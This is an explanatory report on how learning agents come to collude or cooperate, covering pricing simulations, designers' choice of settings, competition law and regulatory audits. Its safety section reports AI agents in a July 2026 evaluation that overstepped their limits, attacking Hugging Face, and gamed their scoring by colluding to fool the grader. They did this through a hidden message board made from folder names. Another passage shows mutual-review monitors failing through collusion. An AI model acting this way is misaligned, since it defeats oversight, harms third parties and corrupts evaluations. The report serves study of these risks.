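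Another concern is that competing sellers may use the same model. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses this case mathematically, using one parameter to represent the model's built-in pricing bias. Two sellers that share a model also share its bias, so they may not have to learn to coordinate.

### Evidence from real markets

The best-known field evidence comes from petrol stations in Germany, where algorithmic pricing became widely available in 2017. Assad and colleagues studied stations with one nearby competitor, comparing them before and after they adopted pricing software. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), they found that margins rose only when both stations adopted it. Frick puts the rise at almost a third and notes that it developed gradually over a couple of years.

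This pattern would be expected if the programs had to learn to collude with each other. If the software had only helped each station predict demand, a station that adopted it alone should have gained too. The gradual rise also suggests learning, but the timing doesn't fit the Q-learning experiments. German stations changed their prices about once an hour, so two years allowed only about 17,500 rounds, a third of what Frick's agents needed and about 2% of what Q-learners needed in the middle of the grid.

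The stations may have used faster methods, pretrained programs, or something other than reinforcement learning. Firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* finds little evidence that Q-learning is common in practice. Simple rules can also raise prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites work by Brown and MacKay in which prices rise for all sellers when some can change prices faster than others, and a study by Musolff that found repricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion.

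Petrol markets also offer a rough check on the role of timing. Since 2001, Western Australia has required stations to change their prices simultaneously, once a day. Conjeaud and colleagues report that most academic studies associate this rule with higher prices and tacit collusion. Germany made prices public without fixing when stations could change them, and competition improved. This contrast is consistent with the simulations by Conjeaud and colleagues, but the two countries differ in many other ways, and the Australian evidence is not specific to algorithms.

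## Would competing designers choose settings that sustain cooperation?

In most of the experiments described so far, both agents had the same settings. But rival firms, or two companies whose robots share a building, would each choose their own. A designer who expects the other agent to be patient and cooperative may do better with one that exploits that agent. So settings that sustain cooperation when both sides use them may not last once each side can change its own.

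Choosing the settings is itself a game, which economists call a meta-game. Each of the two designers picks a combination of α, ε and γ, and their payoff is the reward their own agent earns when the two agents learn together. The game is in equilibrium when neither designer can raise that reward by changing their own settings while the other's stay the same.

### A million pairs of settings

In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo and colleagues simulated this game for two sellers. In each round, each seller's agent picks a whole-number price from 0 to 6. The cheaper seller serves the whole market and sells 6 units minus its price, at no cost. If the prices are equal, the sellers split the market. These rules give the following profits per round:

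| First seller's price | Second seller's price | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | Random | 5.1 (average) | 1.3 (average) |

At a price of 1, neither seller gains by changing its price, so this is the competitive outcome. A monopolist would charge 3.

Each designer could choose among ten values of each setting, with α from 0.01 to 1, ε from 0 to 0.5 and γ from 0 to 1. That makes 1,000 combinations per designer and a million pairings. Each pairing ran 40 times for 40,000 rounds. A designer's payoff was the average profit over all these rounds, including those in which the agents were still learning.

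The game had a single equilibrium, in which both designers chose α = 0.12, ε = 0.278 and γ = 0.22. The agents' prices fluctuated a lot, and their profits were only slightly above the competitive level. With such a low γ, the agents give little weight to future profits and so have little reason to keep prices high. Undercutting a price of 3 raises an agent's profit from 4.5 to 8. Even if the rival could then hold the agent's profit at zero forever, undercutting would be more profitable for the agent unless γ were above 0.44.

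The most profitable pairings, in which no change could help one designer without hurting the other, all matched an agent that learned fast, explored often and was patient with one that learned slowly, explored little and was impatient. The slow learner earned more. The last row of the table shows an extreme case, in which a seller whose rival sets prices purely at random earns more than half of the monopoly profit. The random seller earns about half of what it would earn under competition, so no designer acting independently would choose that role.

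Carissimo and colleagues conclude that strong collusion requires designers to coordinate their settings, which they call algorithm orchestration.

### How far does this result reach?

The equilibrium depends heavily on which profits are counted. In an appendix, Carissimo and colleagues scored the agents only on the strategies they had learned by the end.

| Profits that count | α | ε | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
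| All 40,000 rounds | 0.12 | 0.278 | 0.22 |
| Final strategies only | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.99 |

The 0.22 is probably a misprint, because the appendix describes α as unchanged and 0.22 is not one of the ten equally spaced values. When exploration costs nothing, designers choose much more of it, along with very patient agents. The appendix doesn't report the resulting prices, so it doesn't show that independent designers would collude. But the impatience that ruled out a price of 3 in the main equilibrium is gone.

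Carissimo and colleagues object that scoring only the final strategies makes sense only if the agents train together and then stop learning, which itself takes coordination. This is true of training in a shared market, but a firm could also train its agent in a simulation, against a rival it built itself.

The paper also argues that no designer acting alone would let exploration fade over time, as Calvano and colleagues did to obtain high prices. The simulations can't support this claim, because the simulated designers could choose only constant exploration rates.

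Another finding seems to conflict with the prisoner's dilemma results. When α and ε were both close to zero, prices moved towards the competitive level at every γ, whereas slow learning and rare exploration favoured cooperation in long runs of that game. Carissimo and colleagues don't explain this, but two differences between the experiments might.

The first is the length of the runs. At the lowest nonzero exploration rate, about 0.056, an agent picks any given price at random in about 0.8% of rounds. Over 40,000 rounds, it sees its rival charge a given unusual price about 320 times and tries a given unusual reply to that price only two or three times. With α = 0.01, those tries move the estimate for that reply only 2 to 3% of the way to the correct value. Barfuss and Meylahn's agents, which had eight estimates to learn instead of 49, took on the order of a million rounds at ε = 0.01.

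The games also differ. The sellers' agents saw only the rival's last price, so they could not play win-stay, lose-shift, which depends on both players' last moves. Undercutting was also more tempting. On the scale where R = 1 and P = 0, undercutting a price of 3 earns 2.75, and a single round of competitive prices cannot deter undercutting that earns 2 or more. These explanations are conjectures. Longer runs in which agents see both prices would test them.

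### Agents trained in advance

Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, studied designers who start with trained agents and choose how these should adapt to an unfamiliar rival. They used the market from the experiment by Calvano and colleagues and trained 500 pairs of Q-learners with γ = 0.95. They then sorted the learned strategies into three types:

- **Less colluding** strategies had earned little extra profit with their training partner.
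- **Colluding** strategies had earned high profits with their partner, but a rival playing its best reply could exploit them.
- **Robustly colluding** strategies earned high profits even against a rival playing its best reply.

Each designer chose either a trained agent, selecting its type and a learning rate of 0.5, 0.05 or 0.005, or an untrained agent with a learning rate of 0.5. Trained agents never played against their training partners. Profits counted from the first round, and the main results cover 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes.

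When both sellers had a cost of 1, the game had a collusive equilibrium in which both designers chose a colluding strategy with a learning rate (α) of 0.5, and the profit gain was about 0.7. In another equilibrium, the designers randomised between colluding and robustly colluding strategies, and the gain was about 0.5. A high learning rate protected the exploitable strategies by letting them adapt quickly. Robust strategies usually did better with a low rate, which preserved what they had learned.

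This is evidence against the claim that strong collusion requires coordinated settings. Luo and colleagues also tried a finer range of learning rates, and the collusive outcome remained. However, the designers in their study did not choose γ, and training cost them nothing. Both sides also drew their strategies from agents trained by the same method. The study therefore shows that independent designers may keep collusive agents they already have, but not that they would pay to train them.

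Collusion largely disappeared when the sellers had different costs, 1 and 0.8. The designer with the lower cost mostly chose a less colluding strategy that barely adapted, and the other designer mostly chose robust ones. Luo and colleagues contrast this with the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, where the profit gain was 0.76 even when one seller's cost was twice the other's. Both agents had the same settings in that experiment, so the assumption of identical settings may matter most when firms are unequal.

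Optimistic starting Q-values made agents more willing to try cooperating but easier to exploit. When designers could choose between optimistic and more cautious values, they chose the cautious ones in equilibrium, and collusion was lower.

For language models, designers chose which instructions and what record of earlier play, if any, to give the model. In a test with GPT-5 mini, two of six options were equilibria, both with profits close to the monopoly level. One gave the model a record of play against tit-for-tat and advice to predict its rival's strategy and respond to it. The other gave it a record of play against a robustly colluding Q-learner, without that advice. Without any record, the model charged the competitive price unless the game happened to start at high prices. The games had only four possible prices and lasted 50 rounds, so the evidence is preliminary.

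### Competing on exploration and speed

In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, Conjeaud let designers choose only the exploration rate. The agents had no memory, and payoffs were long-run averages. Conjeaud proved that both designers earn more than the competitive payoff in every equilibrium without randomised choices.

The proof considers what happens when a designer sets its agent's exploration rate, ε, to zero. If the rival agent explores, it will eventually defect enough times in a row to make the first agent defect for good. The rival then learns to defect too, but it still sometimes cooperates when it explores. With T = 1.5, S = −0.2 and a rival that has ε = 0.1, the agent that never explores earns 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075 per round, while its rival earns −0.01. A designer facing an exploring rival can therefore always earn more than the competitive payoff of 0 by setting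 ε to zero. If neither agent explores, some random starting values lead to permanent cooperation, so the expected payoff is again above 0. In any equilibrium, a designer must earn at least as much as it would by setting ε to zero, so its expected payoff is above 0.

Under the theorem, any payoff above the competitive one counts as collusive, even if it is only 0.075 higher. Conjeaud used simulations to estimate how much collusion to expect. In a market with 15 prices, there was one equilibrium in which neither agent explored and another in which both explored more than was best for their joint profit. Best replies mostly led towards the second. An agent that explores more learns sooner that defecting raises its payoff, and it can exploit its rival until the rival learns the same. So each designer has a reason to raise ε, although this shortens the periods of mutual cooperation. In a version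 of the prisoner's dilemma with more players, equilibrium payoffs fell as the number of players rose, partly because each designer had less to lose by exploring more.

This partly reconciles Conjeaud with Carissimo and colleagues. In both studies, independent designers earn more than the competitive payoff but less than the best joint payoff. Conjeaud calls this outcome collusive, while Carissimo and colleagues call it approximately competitive.

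Designers may also compete on learning speed. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) analyses two agents without memory that gradually reduce their probability of cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. The agents always end in mutual defection, but their designers also care about the profits earned before that. The outcome of the designers' competition depends on whether defecting gains more against a cooperator (T − R) or against a defector (P − S).

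If T − R is at least as large as P − S, an agent that learns faster never speeds up its rival's move towards defection and may slow it down, so both designers want the fastest learner they can get. If T − R is smaller, an agent that moves towards defection also makes its rival defect sooner, so a designer can do better with a slower learner. For example, the best learning rate against a rival whose rate is 1 is about 0.91 when T = 9, R = 8, P = −1 and S = −3 and both agents start out cooperating 90% of the time. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues proved that for some payoffs both designers choose moderate rates in equilibrium.

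In the donation game, an agent gains the same amount by defecting whether the other agent cooperates (T − R) or defects (P − S), so designers compete to make their agents learn fast. In the market used by Calvano and colleagues, reduced to the competitive and monopoly prices, T − R is about 0.03 and P − S is about 0.10, so designers could benefit from slow learning. Buyers may then face high prices for a long time, even if the agents are certain to end up competing.

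### Would firms choose Q-learning at all?

A firm can also choose a different algorithm. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, doubt that profit-seeking firms would use the Q-learning agents that Calvano and colleagues studied, partly because the agents learn too slowly. At γ = 0.95 per round, the first 90 rounds account for 99% of the discounted value of a steady profit, and the agents took far longer than that to learn to collude. A firm that discounted future profits at the same rate as its agent would therefore put little value on the profits from collusion.

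The journal version of *Artificial Collusion* also reports that the first alternative pricing rule tested outperformed Q-learning. A firm whose rival used Q-learning would therefore have a reason to switch to the alternative. The experiments also assume that both firms start at the same moment with the same algorithm, settings and list of prices. Den Boer and colleagues think this much synchronisation suggests an explicit cartel agreement.

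These objections are strong for Q-learners that train from scratch in a real market, but weaker for agents trained in simulation, for faster methods such as Frick's, and for language models that charge high prices almost immediately. A firm might set γ to whatever value makes its agent perform well, even if the firm itself is more patient. And if another algorithm beats Q-learning, two firms using it might still collude. Den Boer and colleagues expect that someone could build an effective colluding algorithm, but they consider this much harder than running Q-learning.

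### Protecting a cooperative agent

Designers who want their agents to cooperate for good purposes face the same problem. Suppose one designer's agent plays win-stay, lose-shift and the other's always defects, with T = 1.5 and S = −0.2. The win-stay, lose-shift agent cooperates every other round and averages −0.1, while the defector averages 0.75. The defector could have earned 1 by cooperating, so a well-informed designer would not choose constant defection. But a careless designer might, and the cooperative agent's owner would be worse off too. If T were above 2, always defecting against a win-stay, lose-shift agent that never adapts would earn more than cooperating with it.

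An agent can also try to cooperate and get no response. When Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with a Q-learner, the language model tried to establish high prices, but the Q-learner did not respond, whether or not it was still learning.

Luo and colleagues give a small example of a safer choice, using a version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which designers chose a starting strategy (tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift) and a learning speed (slow or fast). In equilibrium, one agent kept playing tit-for-tat, the other started with win-stay, lose-shift and adapted, and the two cooperated. Ordinary Q-learners would drift away from tit-for-tat, but an agent that barely learns can keep it, which gives an adapting rival a lasting reason to cooperate.

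### Agreeing on a goal and punishing departures

Designers who can talk to each other have another option. In *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 working draft, Clifton and Riché propose that the designers first agree on a welfare function, a formula that scores outcomes for both sides together. Each agent then learns to maximise that score and punishes the other if the other stops doing so. Clifton and Riché aim for a pair of learning algorithms that neither designer would want to replace, which they call a learning equilibrium. This is an equilibrium between designers, which is different from two agents reaching strategies that their updates no longer change.

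The formula for combining the agents' rewards can change which outcome is favoured. Suppose two agents could earn either 10 and 1 or 5 each, and would earn nothing without an agreement. Adding the rewards favours the unequal outcome, 11 to 10, while multiplying them favours the equal one, 25 to 10. Clifton and Riché used the sum in their experiments but treated the choice of formula as an ethical judgement for the designers to make.

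Clifton and Riché's algorithm divides time into blocks. In a normal block, the agent first learns the policy that maximises the agreed score and then follows it. If the other agent departed from the agreed algorithm in the previous block, the agent instead learns and follows a policy that keeps the other's reward low. Punishment ends after one block unless the other agent departs again. Clifton and Riché proved that neither designer can gain in the long run by submitting a different algorithm, if punishment leaves the other agent worse off than cooperation would and no mistake has permanent effects. The proof uses long-run averages, so rewards lost while learning don't count.

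It also assumes perfect monitoring, meaning that each agent can check whether all of the other's actions fit the agreed algorithm. To do this, each agent must know the other's settings as well as its goal, since a different learning rate would lead to different actions.

Without such access, an agent must infer compliance from behaviour. Clifton and Riché's agents checked whether the other agent's recent moves were better explained by the agreed algorithm or by a model that allowed any policy. If the second fitted clearly better, they punished the other agent. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, these agents learned to cooperate with each other and punished an ordinary learner that pursued only its own reward. A version that had to estimate the other agent's learning rate also worked, but the proof doesn't cover these cases.

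Punishing an ordinary learner left the punishing agent with very low rewards in a more complex game, where two agents collect coins on a grid and each loses reward if the other takes a coin of its colour. The ordinary learner also earned less than it would have against a copy of itself, as intended. An agent could also mistake cooperation for defection if the other took an equally good but unexpected route to a coin. The researchers reduced such errors by rewarding both agents for keeping some randomness in their moves, and the method needed a fair amount of tuning.

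The proposal also assumes that each agent knows the other's rewards. A designer could gain by misreporting their agent's rewards, for example by exaggerating how much it needs a shared resource. Clifton and Riché leave this problem open. The method could also sustain collusion. Two sellers could agree to maximise their joint profit, and their agents would then keep prices high and punish any price cut.

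## Why does this matter for safety, and what can regulators check?

Making AI agents more cooperative does not automatically make them safer, because the kind of agreement that helps two robots share a corridor can also help two sellers keep prices high. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of agent groups by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

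| Failure | What the agents want | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| **Miscoordination** | The same thing | They fail to act together |
| **Conflict** | Partly different things | They miss an outcome that would leave some better off and none worse off |
| **Collusion** | Usually partly different things | They cooperate where people need them not to |

By this definition, mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is a conflict, even if neither agent is hostile.

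### Too little cooperation and too much

Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older language model. They trained one copy on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Either rule works well when everyone follows it, but the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

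Conflict can waste a shared resource. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 benchmark in which groups of language-model agents managed a fishing lake, a pasture or industrial pollution. Even with the best of the 15 models tested, the resource survived in 54% of cases. In another experiment from that year, language models controlled eight simulated nations, and all five models tested escalated to some degree, even from a neutral start. Developers have since replaced the models in both experiments, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

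*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) warns that better cooperation, though it should benefit the agents that cooperate, can harm anyone they leave out and undermine competition that serves the public. Research on cooperation may also improve skills such as deception as a by-product. The paper leaves open which improvements in cooperation would benefit society overall.

In AI safety, the people left out could be the ones supervising the agents. Many proposals for controlling advanced AI use one system to check another, an approach that fails if the two cooperate. Suppose two agents take turns reviewing each other's work, and each is rewarded when the other approves its work. Approving flawed work lowers the reviewer's payoff by 1, because someone might notice, and raises the other agent's payoff by 3. This is the donation game from earlier, so win-stay, lose-shift can sustain mutual approval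 once γ exceeds 0.5, which would harm the people who rely on the reviews.

This example shows only that the incentives can have the same form. Hammond and colleagues report that very few studies have tested whether such safety schemes withstand collusion. They also cite Drexler, who argues that developers can prevent collusion fairly easily by restricting the agents' communication, training data and goals.

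### From small games to larger systems

The argument that ordinary learning settings matter for safety has several steps, and some have much better support than others.

AI agents can learn to collude or defect without anyone intending it. This is the best-supported part of the argument. In many simulations by separate groups, agents whose only goal was their own reward learned to keep prices high or to defect.

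There is also good evidence that testing an agent alone is not enough, because cooperation depends on which agents are paired. For example, a tester could turn exploration off and test a grim-trigger agent and a win-stay, lose-shift agent separately, each against a partner that always cooperates. If play starts from mutual cooperation, both agents will cooperate in every round, and the tester can't tell them apart. But when each agent plays a copy of itself with exploration at ε = 0.1, the grim-trigger pair rarely cooperates, while the win-stay, lose-shift pair usually does.

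Even a test with a partner can mislead. The pricing agents trained by Eschenbaum and colleagues stopped colluding when they met unfamiliar rivals, so a regulator that tested such an agent against the regulator's own reference seller could see competitive prices and approve it. Repeating the original training might not resolve this either, because the agents can reach several equilibria, and Bertrand and colleagues stress that it also matters which one they reach.

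A routine change to a learning setting can move a whole group of agents from one equilibrium to another. In the small games described earlier, this follows mathematically, because a slightly higher exploration rate or temperature can eliminate an equilibrium. Hammond and colleagues call such shifts phase transitions and say that the arrival of new agents can also cause them.

But these games have two agents and two actions. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have mostly studied unstable dynamics in small, abstract games with simple learners. Changing one setting could plausibly tip a large group of deployed language-model agents into different behavior, but this is an inference, not an observed fact.

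In real markets, interacting programs can quickly make a situation worse. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Hammond and colleagues report that later studies found high-frequency trading programs did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances. The crash involved no change in a learning setting, so it supports concern about fast interactions in general rather than about γ, ε or α.

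### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents cooperated on a large scale when they were supposed to be working alone. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, each in an isolated environment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside evaluation group METR, examines what followed.

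The agents could install software from a shared store. One of them discovered that it could create folders there whose names other agents could read, so it wrote a request for help as a folder name. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. About 1,200 agents eventually used this unsanctioned message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

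Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They worked together to find a way to fool the program that would score them, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this program worked. In Hammond and colleagues' terms, this was collusion, because the agents cooperated when the evaluators needed them to work separately.

The case strengthens the argument against testing agents only in isolation. METR judged that the group achieved things a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a long time. Some experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task so that others could learn from the result. The case also suggests that restricting communication may be hard, because the agents built their channel out of a tool they needed for ordinary work.

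The cooperation doesn't look much like the reciprocity in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where an agent helps now because it expects a return later. On the message board, agents acting as recruiters looked for others that had little of their working budget left and persuaded them to run the risky experiments. These agents had almost no time left to get help in return. Some also believed they would fail whatever they did, so they had little to lose by helping. METR attributes participation in the attack partly to a general inclination to help "peers".

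The incident does not show that learning settings caused the agents' behaviour. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI's technical report on the incident explains it in terms of tasks and rewards, not discount factors, exploration rates or learning rates. During training, agents had sometimes earned rewards for cheating or for breaking into parts of their environment, which reinforced these habits. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes they extended this behaviour to channels it had not provided.

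The impossible tasks mattered too. The 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. A designer who looked only at γ, ε and α would have missed all of these causes.

As early as 27 June, OpenAI's staff had also traced an alert to agents using the software store as an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not recognise at the time that the communication was significant.

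### What competition law can reach

Competition law has long dealt with unwanted cooperation, but it mostly applies to agreements. In the United States, rivals break the law if they agree to keep prices high, but generally not if each independently watches the other's prices and decides that undercutting would not raise its profits. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* quotes a US appeals court that explained why in 1988. The court did not consider such pricing desirable, but thought it "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy" for it.

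The court's practical objection was that a judge can hardly order managers to ignore what their competitors charge. Software weakens that objection, because a judge could order a firm to remove rivals' past prices from its program's inputs. The agreement is still missing, though, and two firms whose agents separately learn to collude may never have communicated.

California's *AB 325*, which the governor signed on 6 October 2025 with effect from 1 January 2026, makes it unlawful to use or distribute a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a contract, trust or conspiracy to restrain trade. The law firm Pillsbury explains that a second provision prohibits coercing another firm to adopt the price such an algorithm recommends. The definition, quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability*, covers any method used by two or more persons that draws on competitor data to influence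 a price or other commercial term.

The agents in most of the pricing experiments would fall outside these provisions if each firm had built its own. Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* quotes a statement that businesses using their own proprietary tools "remain unaffected". If two sellers independently buy the same language model and it reads competitors' prices, the model might count as a common pricing algorithm, but a plaintiff would still have to prove an agreement or coercion.

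AB 325 also makes it easier to bring a case. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a complaint under the state's main antitrust law must state facts that make an agreement plausible, but it doesn't have to rule out that the firms acted independently. This could help plaintiffs reach the stage at which firms must hand over evidence, such as code and training records. Daily Journal's *AB 325 and SB 763* says the change lowers the standard for complaints but leaves the prohibited conduct the same.

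Other states and cities have concentrated on software that recommends rents. The Daily Journal article gives New York's bill A1417B as an example. In the leading federal case, which also concerns rents, the Justice Department alleged that RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents, relied on sensitive, unpublished information from competing landlords, and that the software had features to limit rent decreases.

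The settlement requires RealPage to stop using competitors' nonpublic data to set rents and bars it from training its models on data from active leases. According to a Justice Department filing, the company also may not collect such data through market surveys or help landlords discuss pricing strategies with each other. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported in May that the court had approved the deal, but its summary called the approval preliminary.

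RealPage pooled information from the many landlords it served, so the authorities had a central firm to sue and a flow of data to stop. Separately trained Q-learners have no such firm or data flow, and they can learn to collude by observing public prices, so limits on nonpublic data would not affect them.

European law likewise looks for an agreement or a "concerted practice", meaning coordination that falls short of an agreement. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm as under the firm's control, much like an employee, so a firm cannot escape liability by blaming its software. This settles who is responsible for illegal coordination, but not whether independent learning counts as coordination. In Britain, a 2021 research paper from the Competition and Markets Authority described the risk that algorithms could learn to collude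 without any contact between firms, but it did not create a rule against such collusion.

### Three ways to check a pricing algorithm

If the law prohibited some forms of independent collusion, regulators would need a way to recognise them. One proposal is to examine the program, another is to examine the seller's results, and a third is to examine the pattern of market prices.

Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law should prohibit certain kinds of pricing algorithm. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* describes this as a general ban on algorithms whose prices depend on rivals' past prices. To enforce such a ban, a regulator would need the code, or a working copy it could test with invented price histories.

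Such a ban would remove the memory that agents need to punish price cuts. But it would prohibit the nearly competitive agents that Carissimo and colleagues found in their game between designers, since they respond to the rival's last price. It would also not cover agents that keep prices high without watching their rivals, such as memoryless learners that explore too little.

A narrower ban could cover only algorithms that punish price cuts, but punishment can be hard to tell from ordinary competition. In the market used by Calvano and colleagues, when one agent was forced to cut its price from 1.78 to 1.58, the other responded by charging about 1.55. A seller not trying to punish the cut would have charged even less, about 1.52, because that is the most profitable reply to 1.58. The prices before the cut are more revealing, because both agents were charging 1.78 when either could have earned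 more in that round by charging less.

**Audits of regret.** Hartline, Long and Zhang built a test on this idea in 2024. For each price a seller charged, the auditor calculates how much more the seller could have earned by charging a different price in the same rounds, with rivals' prices unchanged. This amount is called regret. If both sellers charge 1.78, each earns 0.323 per round, but either could have earned 0.355 by charging 1.60. The regret is 0.032, about 10% of profit. If both charge the competitive price of 1.47, regret is zero.

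A colluding seller might object that undercutting its rival would have started a price war. The audit is designed to disregard this objection, because the threat of a price war sustains the collusion. It therefore detects high prices whether they result from punishment or from poor learning, and it needs only the audited seller's data, not the rival's code.

Those data must show what other prices would have earned. The original audit required an algorithm to give every available price some chance of being used, so it had to keep exploring. In a 2025 refinement, Hartline, Wang and Zhang dropped this requirement. Their auditor calculates the highest regret consistent with the data, so a seller that has tried few prices may fail because it cannot show that its price was good.

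The audit also depends on knowing the seller's costs. A seller that charges 1.78 and has a true cost of 1 could claim a cost of 1.35. Its regret would then disappear, because 1.78 would be its best reply to a rival charging the same. Hartline, Wang and Zhang recognise this weakness and suggest that regulators accept only costs that are reasonable for the industry.

Carissimo and colleagues propose a test of whether the designers chose their settings independently. It needs only the two sellers' prices over time, which a regulator could often collect without the firms' help. The test compares the observed prices with those that Q-learners produce in simulation when each designer has chosen the best settings against the other's. In their game, the simulated prices fluctuate a lot, follow a similar pattern for both sellers and stay near the bottom of the price range. If the observed prices lack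 any of these features, the test rejects the hypothesis that the designers competed.

A rejection is weak evidence of collusion, however. Two shops that always charge the competitive price would fail the test because their prices don't fluctuate, and honest sellers with different costs could fail because their prices differ. The test would also flag the independent designers studied by Luo and colleagues, who could reach a collusive equilibrium without coordinating. Colluding firms might also pass by adding random variation to their prices, if they kept the average low enough.

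The simulated comparison is valid only if the real sellers use similar algorithms in a similar market. Carissimo and colleagues say their greatest limitation is not knowing what companies actually use.

| Check | Data needed | Could wrongly accuse | Could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ban on using rivals' past prices** | Code or a working copy | Sellers that respond competitively to rivals | High prices set without watching rivals |
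| **Audit of regret** | One seller's prices, results and costs | Sellers that have tried too few prices | Sellers that overstate their costs |
| **Test for coordinated settings** | Both sellers' prices | Sellers with steady prices or different costs | Colluders that imitate the expected pattern |

The regret audit is the most useful of the three for protecting buyers, because it measures whether a seller is passing up profitable price cuts and doesn't depend on a particular learning algorithm. It cannot establish that anyone intended to collude, so under present law a failed audit would be a reason to investigate rather than proof of an offence.

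A regulator could also change the market instead of judging the sellers, for example by changing the tick size, the smallest step by which prices can move. The advice on whether to make it larger or smaller is unsettled. Hammond and colleagues cite the same study once as evidence that larger steps obstruct collusion and once in support of smaller ones. The agents trained by Calvano and colleagues colluded less when they had more prices to choose from, which favours smaller steps. But that may be because the larger table made learning harder.

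### Checks outside markets

Agents that do not set prices are even harder for regulators to assess, because there is usually no benchmark like the competitive price, and too little cooperation can do harm as well as too much. Hammond and colleagues recommend testing agents from different developers together before they interact in real use. They suggest that governments help to arrange these tests, because developers may not want to reveal their systems to competitors. For pricing agents, an independent body would have to run the tests, because firms that exchanged their agents could learn how to make them collude.

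Records could also help, but documents that describe a finished model are of limited use if the agent continues to learn. Hammond and colleagues point to "reward reports", which track how a system changes after release. If these reports also recorded changes to γ, ε, α and the agent's usual partners, investigators could check whether a sudden shift in a group's behaviour followed one of those changes.

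Hammond and colleagues also raise the possibility of direct limits for the most important systems, including pauses when behaviour crosses a threshold and caps on the size and frequency of learning updates. Capping the size of updates acts much like lowering the learning rate. Such a cap might stabilise a power grid, but a low learning rate often favours cooperation among memory-one agents, so the same cap could help pricing agents to collude. Regulators would therefore have to set these limits separately for each use, depending on whether they want the agents to cooperate.

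## How can a designer choose and test the settings?

Barfuss and Meylahn give designers three criteria for choosing γ, ε, α and K. A cooperative equilibrium should exist and have a large basin of attraction, it should be more stable than the other equilibria, and the agents should reach it as quickly as possible. Before applying these criteria, a designer has to decide whether cooperation is desirable.

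Suppose two irrigation controllers draw on the same well, and one water authority chooses the settings for both. In each round, a controller either takes its share (cooperates) or pumps extra (defects). Pumping extra raises its own payoff by 0.25 and lowers the other's by 1.25, whatever the other does. With R = 1 and P = 0, this gives T = 1.25 and S = −0.25.

### Who gains and who pays?

In *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) define collusion as behavior that, compared with the one-round equilibrium, earns the agents more and leaves a third party worse off. The authority can apply this test by estimating how well outsiders do under mutual cooperation and under mutual defection. If a village uses the same well, it gains when the controllers draw less water, so their cooperation is welcome.

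The answer could be different for the same four payoffs if the controllers belonged to two companies that sell the water. Holding back would then raise the price, and buyers would pay for the companies' gains. Sivachandran and Paleja's formal definition also requires that the agents punish defection. A designer can ignore that requirement at this stage, because high prices hurt buyers just as much when they result from poor learning.

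### Choosing γ and ε

The existence formula gives the lowest γ at which win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium. At ε = 0.1, this is 0.5 / (2 × 0.9²), or about 0.31. That is too low for a designer to aim for, because always defect is also an equilibrium, and agents may find it harder to leave than win-stay, lose-shift.

The smallest gap in Q-values under each strategy is a better target, since chance is less likely to reverse a larger gap. For always defect, the gap is 0.25, the gain from pumping extra. For win-stay, lose-shift, it is 0.81γ − 0.25, because cooperating after mutual cooperation loses 0.25 now and gains an average of 0.81 in the next round. The gaps are equal at γ = 0.62, twice the minimum γ needed for win-stay, lose-shift to exist.

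| γ | What changes above this value, at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| **0.23** | Grim trigger becomes an equilibrium |
| **0.31** | Win-stay, lose-shift becomes an equilibrium |
| **0.62** | Win-stay, lose-shift has a larger gap than always defect |
| **0.93** | Grim trigger is no longer an equilibrium |

If γ is between 0.95 and 0.99, the only rival equilibrium is therefore to always defect. The authority could start at 0.99, because Barfuss and Meylahn used that value for the same game.

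The gaps also suggest an upper limit for ε of about 0.29 at γ = 0.99. Above that, win-stay, lose-shift has a smaller gap than always defect, although it remains an equilibrium until ε reaches about 0.5. This is consistent with the low cooperation that Barfuss and Meylahn found at ε = 0.3. Because the comparison ignores differences in how noisy the Q-values are, ε should stay well below the limit, as 0.1 does.

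Exploration at this rate lowers the average payoff of two controllers that play win-stay, lose-shift from 1 to 0.86 per round. The authority can lower ε once the controllers have learned to cooperate, but training new pairs at ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 would be riskier, because grim trigger is again an equilibrium at those settings.

### Choosing α and K, and estimating the time

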